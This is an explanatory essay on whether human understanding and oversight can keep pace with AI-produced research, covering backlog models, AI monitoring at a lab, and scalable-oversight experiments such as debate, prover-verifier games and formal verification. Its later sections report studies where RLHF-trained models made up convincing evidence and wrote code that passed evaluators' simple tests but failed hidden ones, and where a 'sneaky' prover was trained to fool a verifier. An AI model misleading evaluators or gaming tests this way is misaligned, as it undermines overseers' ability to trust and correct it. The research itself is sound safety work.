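| Experts learn twice as fast | 200 | 800 |
| One reader per result is enough | 500 | 500 |
| Experts learn ten times as fast | 1,000 | 0 |

Even the tenfold improvement would soon be too little if discovery kept speeding up. If AI's output doubled the following year, half of the 2,000 new results would join the backlog.

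The assumption of 200 hours is reasonable. At 500 hours a year, an expert would spend almost five months on one result, and the mathematician Antieau (2026), in *Fast math/slow math*, lists reading a single paper over several months among the great pleasures of the work. The assumption of 200 experts may be too high. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, recalls a specialist in an obscure branch of mathematics who thought only 20 or 30 people anywhere could follow her research. A field of 25 experts would absorb only 12 or 13 results a year.

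A whole profession has far more time. The United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians (Braverman, 2026, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*). If each spent 500 hours a year studying new results, together they could absorb 4,000 results a year. Grossman reports that OpenAI's October manuscripts covered 372 open problems, so understanding all the solutions would take about 9% of that study time. A field therefore runs short of readers with the right expertise, since an expert on fluids can't easily take over a paper about prime numbers.

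### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones has studied why the right readers become harder to find. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly. Jones found signs of both among US inventors, whose age at first invention rose over time and who became more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

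A backlog would add to this burden, because new results would build on ones that nobody had studied. In the model, if a result depends on three others from the backlog, a reader needs 800 hours to understand it instead of 200. Narrower specialisation reduces what each reader has to learn but leaves fewer readers for each result.

The programmer Borretti (2026) takes this to its extreme in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, predicting that AI will eventually work so far from elementary mathematics that nobody could reach its results in a lifetime, however narrowly they specialised. This would follow if the path to the frontier only got longer, but mathematicians also find shortcuts.

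### When one step stays human

In the model so far, AI doesn't wait for people to understand one result before it produces the next. If it has to wait, people keep up but discovery slows down. Suppose understanding takes a fifth of the time in a research project, and AI does everything else s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1/5 + (4/5)/s)

If AI does four-fifths of the work on a project and becomes 10 times as fast at that share, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI becomes 100 times as fast, the project goes about 4.8 times as fast. The overall speedup can never pass 5, because the fifth that people do takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

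For example, dynomight estimates a 50% gain in productivity. AI would produce a gain of that size if it made about a third of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, since 1/(2/3) = 1.5. dynomight compares this to flying from London to Rome. A plane ten times as fast would shorten the journey by much less than a factor of ten, because the passenger would still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

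Dynomight still spends time on understanding, but also on other steps, such as thinking of theorems worth proving. Another mathematician, Aaron Pixton (2026), singles out understanding. He finds AI useful for tasks such as routine coding, but these never took much of his time, and he would gain more from help with understanding mathematics. He thinks AI became a net help to his understanding in 2026, though the effect is still fairly small.

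Better teaching would raise the limit. If explanations halved the time people needed for understanding, the maximum speed-up would rise from 5 times to 10 times. dynomight thinks mathematics could go "a lot" faster with a human brain still in the loop. A company that waits for its researchers to understand each result therefore has a commercial reason to make its AI a better teacher, but also to stop waiting. Borretti predicts that firms that keep people in the loop for the sake of understanding will lose to firms that don't.

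### Does every result need readers?

The two-rate model treats all results alike, but most aren't worth 1,000 hours of experts' time. If only one in ten is, the field in the example can keep up exactly.

Somebody then has to choose which results to study, and AI could help. The mathematician Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, imagines AI systems that collect researchers' ideas and pass each one to the people who could use it. Such systems could also distribute AI's own results. Mistakes would usually do little harm in mathematics, where a neglected theorem can wait, but they could do great harm in safety work, where the neglected result might be the one that reveals a danger. Using a second AI wouldn't remove this risk because, as Idrissi notes, different models' errors are not independent. Braverman objects that people must decide for themselves what matters to them, however capable AI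 becomes.

Later theories also make earlier work easier to learn. Students now learn in a year or two the calculus that occupied some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century for decades. AI can do some of this simplification itself, as it did when it made the proof of the Riemann hypothesis more than 100 times shorter within days. This is a good reason to doubt Borretti's prediction about lifetimes. But simplification helps an overseer less than a mathematician, because an overseer who must approve a new AI system this month can't use a simplification that arrives in five years.

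In much of science, experiments slow discovery too. If a drug trial lasts three years, researchers have three years to study the drug, however quickly AI proposed it. Some laboratories are removing this delay. In *AI’s black box problem*, Malone describes an automated laboratory that ran 355 experiments on new materials in 17 days, or about 21 a day. In ordinary materials research, a single round of trial and error can take days or weeks. A backlog is most likely where researchers need no physical experiments, as in mathematics and much of AI research.

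### The legibility problem

Legibility is how easily a competent human reader can follow and check a piece of work. The computational biologist Matthew Carter, in an essay for Asimov Press, uses the term "legibility problem" for the risk that scientific knowledge produced by AI becomes incompatible with human understanding. AI systems might use concepts that don't correspond to ours, or write for other AI systems rather than people. Carter distinguishes this from the problem of seeing what happens inside a neural network. Researchers could trace every step of a model's computation and still not understand the theory it had produced.

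Carter's main fear is that discoveries will be lost in a mass of AI output that no human institution can sort through or use. He proposes a "translation layer", software that would make AI's findings intelligible to people. He also wants AI systems designed to explain rather than discover, and new public collections of AI findings. Preprint servers and the protein database UniProt are partial precedents for these collections.

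This is an untested research proposal. In the two-rate model, a translation layer could reduce the expert hours each result requires, but not increase the total hours experts have available. Somebody would also have to check that the translation matched the original. The written and computer-checked versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not match, although both came from the same company.

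Some scientists are less worried, because scientists have long used things they could not explain. One of Carter's own examples is metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Carter replies that people arrived at metformin through a long series of their own experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. But the trials showed what the drug did to patients, and they would have been just as informative if a machine had suggested it.

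The physicist David Sutherland takes a similar view of AI in his field. He told Malone that other researchers being able to reproduce a result matters more than their being able to interpret the model behind it. That seems right for particle physics, where large committees check the work before publication and a mistaken result harms nobody. Reproducibility is less reassuring when the first serious failure could be a disaster, or when a system might behave differently in use than in tests.

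Borretti doubts that discoveries will go unused. He expects AI systems to use new mathematics to do new science, and new science to do new engineering, without anybody needing to understand any of it. If he is right, people will live among devices whose effects nobody can foresee, which is much worse for oversight than missing out on some benefits, as Carter's view implies they will. Borretti doesn't welcome this future and thinks people can still choose to avoid it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, sees the same choice in OpenAI's 372 results. He is sure that some would have practical value once mathematicians understood the ideas in them, and he takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave that task to AI too.

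### Four acts of oversight

"Oversight" covers several activities that need different amounts of understanding. Suppose a company's AI research agent invents a new way to train language models. The agent reports that the method halves the cost of training and that the resulting model is no more likely to help with dangerous requests. The company then has four things to do.

| Act of oversight | Question in this case | Who has to understand what |
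|---|---|---|
| Checking correctness | Are the reported figures right? | An engineer must know how to rerun the tests, and software can do most of the work |
| Checking that the AI answered the right question | Do the tests cover the dangers that matter? | A safety specialist must understand the tests and their purpose, but not how the method works |
| Foreseeing consequences | What will the method do in conditions nobody has tested? | At least a few specialists must understand why the method works |
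| Deciding whether to proceed | Is the saving worth the remaining risk? | The people in charge must understand what could go wrong and how sure the specialists are |

Checking correctness can best keep pace with discovery because computers can do much of it. Checking whether a result answers the right question takes human judgment, but much less time than a full explanation, just as the statement of a theorem is far shorter than its proof. Suppose this check takes two experts ten hours each per result. Checking 1,000 results would then take 20,000 of the field's 100,000 hours. The remaining 80,000 hours would be enough to understand 80 results in depth.

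In that case, experts could still check what AI had been asked to do long after they could no longer foresee the consequences of most of its answers. Foreseeing consequences would suffer most from a growing backlog. AI might help with it, for example if two systems debated a method's risks in front of a human judge. A company can also learn from trials, as doctors did with metformin, if any harm appears quickly and is reversible. It could try the new training method on a small model first. But a small model may lack the abilities that would make a large one dangerous, so a successful trial would not show that the method is safe for a large one.

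People don't need to understand a method themselves to decide whether to use it. A patient can sensibly agree to an operation she could never perform if the surgeon explains what might go wrong. But she relies on the surgeon's understanding. If nobody understands why a training method works, the people in charge can rely only on test results and the AI's record.

It also matters where the people who understand a discovery are. Braverman thinks a world where machines do most of the thinking can't be governed if everyone defers blindly to their output. He wants mathematically trained people throughout industry, government and daily life, and calls this "a form of defense in depth". The five readers in the two-rate model would not provide that protection if they all worked for the company that made the discovery.

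### The European duty to understand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a duty of this kind. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret the output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop the system.

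The duty is to understand the system, not every result it produces. A recruiter who uses AI to rank job applicants might need to know that it is unreliable for people returning from a long career break. She can learn this without following the calculation behind each ranking. Once someone has discovered such a limitation, explaining it is the kind of ordinary teaching that AI tutors already do fairly well. Discovering the limitations is harder, and a developer that replaces its model every few months has to keep repeating that work.

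Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary of the original proposal by the law firm Kennedys, lists human oversight under Article 14 among the postponed duties. Forkast reports that the date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules has moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

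Annex III covers uses such as hiring, education and policing. It does not list AI research, so even after 2027 Article 14 won't generally require a company's staff to understand an AI that helps design the company's next model.

### AI research done by AI

AI already does much of this work at Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of its research and development Claude performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

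Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the concern that AI taking the lead will make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But the 26% figure measures who did the work, not who understood it. A researcher might study everything Claude did on a project it led, or barely look at one on which they collaborated.

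The estimate also depends on AI. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into types. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. If both models tended to misjudge the same kind of work, the second would not correct the first one's errors.

Anthropic uses software to monitor more AI activity than people could read. Some of it checks AI agents' actions before they happen. According to IT之家, this software blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August, or over 20,000. Other software examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Around 50 of the highest-priority transcripts go to human reviewers. Spending half an hour on each of the 100,000 would take 50,000 hours a week, or about 1,250 full-time reviewers.

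So Anthropic already relies on AI to sort what matters. That may work well for catching an agent that deletes files or tries to get around a restriction, and most of the flagged transcripts may be harmless. But this monitoring checks how agents behave, not whether the research they produce will have unforeseen consequences.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this research from outside. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This suggests that the need for human understanding has not yet slowed the work much. But a doubling is well below the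 fivefold limit in the earlier example, so it can't show whether such a limit exists.

The assessment also shows that even specialists find it hard to foresee consequences. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. For the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Outside experts therefore can't check METR's reasoning, and better teaching would not help them do so.

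Despite uncertainty about the evidence, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Anthropic has warned that this kind of understanding could get worse if AI became able to improve itself without people. Rare cases of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood", in the company's words as quoted by The Decoder. Anthropic therefore wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development so that safety research can keep up. In the two-rate model, cutting discovery from 1,000 results a year to 100 would stop the backlog growing just as well as making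 explanation ten times as efficient. Slowing discovery would require no advance in teaching, but a company that slowed down alone would risk losing to competitors that didn't.

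## Experiments on judging AI work beyond the judge's own ability

A juror can decide a case about a collapsed bridge without training as an engineer, as long as experts on both sides explain the evidence. If people could judge AI's work in a similar way, overseers would need much less teaching than premise 4 assumes. Researchers have tested several methods for this, usually on questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, so they can count how often the judge is right.

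### Questioning the AI

The simplest method is to let people talk to the AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered difficult questions substantially better than either the model or the people did alone. This suggested that an overseer might find an AI's mistakes by questioning it.

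Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have done well mainly by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model gets 75% of the others right. Together they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 83%, even though she catches none of the model's mistakes on questions she couldn't already answer. Her knowledge adds less to the score as models come to know more.

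Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions that few people could answer unaided, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and its answer was correct on three of the four. They got 55% right alone and 71% after questioning the model, but would have got 75% by accepting all of the model's answers.

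Participants did reach the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies to different questions. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but not clearly better overall. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

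*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats this kind of conversation as a series of checks that a person may carry out badly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in a check. If these figures are 20% and 10%, a false claim would survive a single check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most about 3% of the time (0.3³ ≈ 0.03). But a person who misunderstands the subject will probably make the same mistake each time, so three checks may catch few more false claims than one.

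### Two models and a judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than people. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the debater with the true answer should usually win.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds, writing up to 150 words per round. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. In a setup researchers call consultancy, other judges read arguments from a single model, which defended the wrong answer half the time.

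| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% correct | 48% correct |
| One model arguing for an answer | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Earlier readers who had the full stories answered 89% of such questions correctly, though Khan and colleagues expected them to do better on the clearer questions used here. So judges who had read at most 900 words of argument came fairly close to people who had read the story. The judges also had a good sense of when they were right. When the researchers kept only answers given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%.

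In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because the debater arguing for the true answer benefited more from the extra skill. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, since future models will probably be more persuasive.

But the result depended on the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could have made up a story in which that answer was right. An engineer judging a debate about a new way to train models may have no trusted text to check it against. Experiments could provide evidence, but someone would have to run them and explain what they showed.

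Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models judging in place of people. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, it did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize the result this way in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

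### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Researchers have more recently tested judges who already have an opinion, as most overseers do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Reading a debate between two AI models made their judgments of factual claims 6.9 percentage points more accurate, while consultancy made them 1.3 points less accurate. After a debate, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were correct 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

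Carro and colleagues ran five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on little-known science and technology such as supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no hidden text to quote.

Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the true statement, worse than guessing because the false beliefs misled them. Afterwards, 57.6% did. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate therefore helped, but with only about 100 people in each experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. It is also far below the 88% in the earlier study, whose judges were selected and trained and had access to verified quotations.

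Combining several judges worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another had no measurable benefit.

### Do judges understand, or only choose?

A judge who picks the right answer because one debater caught the other in a false quotation may learn hardly anything about the subject. Khan and colleagues measured how often judges chose correctly, which was 88% of the time, but not whether those judges could have answered a different question about the same story.

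Carro and colleagues came closer to testing this. Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered another about the same technology. For example, the debate might be about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The second question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A reader who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners really flew could work out the answer to the second question.

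In this group, accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterwards. Carro and colleagues see signs that the benefit carries over to new questions, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% scored by judges who answered the debated question. But the 95% interval ran from 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Even a clear success would show only that participants had learned one general fact and applied it, not that they could explain it.

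Debate has helped people choose correct answers, but there is little evidence that they understand the subject better afterwards. Choosing correctly might be enough for grading an AI's answers during training. Debate is less useful to an engineer who has to predict what a new method will do in untested conditions, because people will only hold debates about dangers that someone has already thought of.

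Replacing the human judges with AI would save time, but the results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests without assigned beliefs, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the fall. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority tended to give way, more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of different models tended to do the opposite.

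Premise 5 depends most on whether such methods keep working as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises work by Engels and colleagues, who studied oversight in four games, one of them debate. For a given gap in ability, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

### Training on human approval

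The debate experiments mostly used models that had not been specially trained to fool their judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training rewards a model for seeming right. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

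Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks and had people evaluate the models' answers from before and after training. For questions about a long passage, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. As a stand-in for human ratings, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the set, because the students tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

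| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers to similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General ratings from a public chatbot site | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple programming tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

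Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence, and evaluators noticed. After training, it argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators couldn't follow, so they had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

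The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. Developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as proofs. But the problem arose because training rewarded what looked right to a hurried person, and training still does this wherever people's approval is the only available feedback.

### A tutor that wants good ratings

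An AI tutor could drift in the same way if its developer trained it on pupils' satisfaction. Pupils can tell whether a lesson was pleasant and seemed clear, but they often can't tell what they have failed to learn. Suppose one style of explanation satisfies 90% of pupils and leaves 50% able to solve a new problem unaided, while a more demanding style satisfies 70% and leaves 65% able to solve it. Training on ratings would favour the first style, but training on pupils' unaided results would favour the second. The tutor wouldn't have to intend to deceive, just as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment weren't instructed to mislead anyone.

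Testing the pupil alone guards against this because a convincing but empty explanation won't help her solve a problem she hasn't seen. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

The test has to be broad, though. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests. A tutor whose pupils always take the same short quiz could learn to teach only what the quiz covers. Its developer would need to vary the questions, keep them hidden from the tutor, and test some pupils weeks later.

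For a new discovery, somebody also has to know the right answers to the test. If the test asks an engineer to predict how a safety measure will behave in new cases, the company can find the answers by running those cases, provided they are safe to try. Rewarding the AI for the accuracy of her predictions rather than for her approval would give it a reason to explain the measure's weaknesses.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

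Developers can also train an AI to produce work that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The training went in rounds:

1. The researchers trained the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learned to give correct ones a higher score.
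2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training material and started the next round with a fresh verifier.

Suppose Tom has 12 marbles, which is 4 fewer than Ann has. A sneaky solution might state that Ann has 12 − 4 = 8 marbles, when she has 16, and then do the rest of the problem correctly. Once the verifier has seen many such solutions, the sneaky prover has to find a subtler trick, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can distinguish from tricks.

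To see whether this also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave human readers 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. A model trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI reports that readers made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models. With the prover-verifier method, readers became faster and more accurate over successive rounds of training. By the end of training, readers could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those it wrote before training, although it now solved many more problems.

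The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The loss gives a company a commercial reason not to train for legibility, especially if its customers see only the answers.

To reduce the legibility tax, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training a solver only for correctness, then training a separate "translator" model to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker system can check. This resembles Carter's proposed translation layer for science, on a small scale. It would let a company leave its most capable model unchanged and use a separate model to make its solutions clear.

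Both methods make it easier for readers to use what they already know, but neither teaches them anything new. Kirchner and colleagues' readers already understood primary-school arithmetic. Similarly, a number theorist could check a clearly written proof if she knew every concept in it, but clear steps wouldn't help her much if the main idea were new to her. The researchers also needed an answer key to train both models, and no key exists for an unsolved problem.

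The gap in ability between the verifier and the prover also matters. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read, perhaps because such a small verifier couldn't check the work. If people fall too far behind an AI, training it to satisfy them might fail for the same reason.

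### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal verification avoids relying on a weak reader by having a computer check the proof. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

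A proof can cover every input, but such testing never can, because even a ten-byte file has more than a trillion trillion possible contents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs built on the libraries would finish without a crash or memory error for any input under 64 megabytes. While doing so, it found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

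Reading the 180 million lines of proofs that Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* would take a person more than five years at one line per second without a break. Nobody has to read them, because the computer checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, since the checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

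Here, verification replaces understanding. A company could rely on one of these libraries not to crash under the stated conditions even if no employee understood how the library worked or why the proof succeeded. This is strong evidence against premise 4 as it applies to checking correctness, the first of the four acts of oversight.

### Saying what was meant

People still have to decide what to prove. Suppose a programmer wants to verify a function that sorts a list, and she states the requirement as "the output is in increasing order". A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. She also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The checker can't detect that she left this out, because it only tests the function against the requirements she wrote.

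The proofs about the 123 libraries have a similar limit. A library that displays photographs could turn every picture black and still never crash. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of RISC-V processors and the Linux operating system, so somebody has to judge whether the model matches the machine that will run the software.

Even specialists get such statements wrong. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to verify the mathematics behind the company's project VEIL. A mistake in the part that people had to take on trust made one theorem weaker than the paper's version. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, although the weaker one would have been easier. The company found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people review the work, so presentation still matters even when a computer checks the proof. It recommends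 building such a tool early.

In mathematics, it is often easy to check what has been proved. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is enormous, but a schoolchild could check the statement it proves, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) gives in one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The statement "This model will not help anyone do serious harm" is about as short, but nobody knows how to express it formally.

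### A valid proof of a different argument

A formal proof can also fail to match the explanation that comes with it, as happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how with a simple example. The claim is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

This is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1 instead of 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so anyone who took the Lean check as confirming the original argument would have been wrong.

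This can happen because the model keeps revising its Lean proof until the checker accepts it. The checker tests whether the proof establishes the theorem, not whether it follows the written reasoning. If the written reasoning is faulty, the model can succeed only by finding a different argument.

The mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's work are more technical. In one lemma, the written paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. In another place, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. Lean has checked the theorem itself, so these mismatches don't cast doubt on it. Bastounis and colleagues' point is that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. This matters to an overseer who reads the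 paper to foresee what else its method could do.

Translating the Lean proof back into ordinary language doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to check that translation too. AI can help with the comparison. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages they suspected, it identified each mismatch in under four minutes. Checking by hand was slow and delicate. But they had told it where to look, and they still had to confirm what it found.

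### How much teaching each method needs

All these methods reduce what an overseer has to learn, but by different amounts.

| Method | What the person still has to learn | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one AI | Enough to notice contradictions and evasions | People did worse than if they had accepted every answer |
| Debate | Enough to follow both arguments and weigh their evidence | Accuracy was much lower without verified quotations |
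| Training for legibility | Every concept that the solution uses | Readers already knew the material |
| Formal verification | What the formal statement means and what it leaves out | It covers only requirements that people can state exactly |

When the ideas are new, legibility training requires the most teaching, because the reader has to check the solution herself. Debate requires less, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes and the judge can concentrate on the points in dispute. A formal proof requires no teaching about the solution, but it does require a very exact understanding of the goal, which few people have until someone shows them what they left out.

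The methods could also support one another. Two AI systems could debate whether a formal requirement, which is much shorter than the proof, misses anything important. If one of them pointed out that an empty list satisfies the programmer's requirement for sorting, she would see the problem immediately, even if she would never have thought of it herself. She would learn from this counterexample what the requirement misses, and she could check it without trusting either debater. For a requirement such as "do no serious harm", however, the debaters might disagree about whether an example was a counterexample, and she would have to understand the dispute well enough to settle it.
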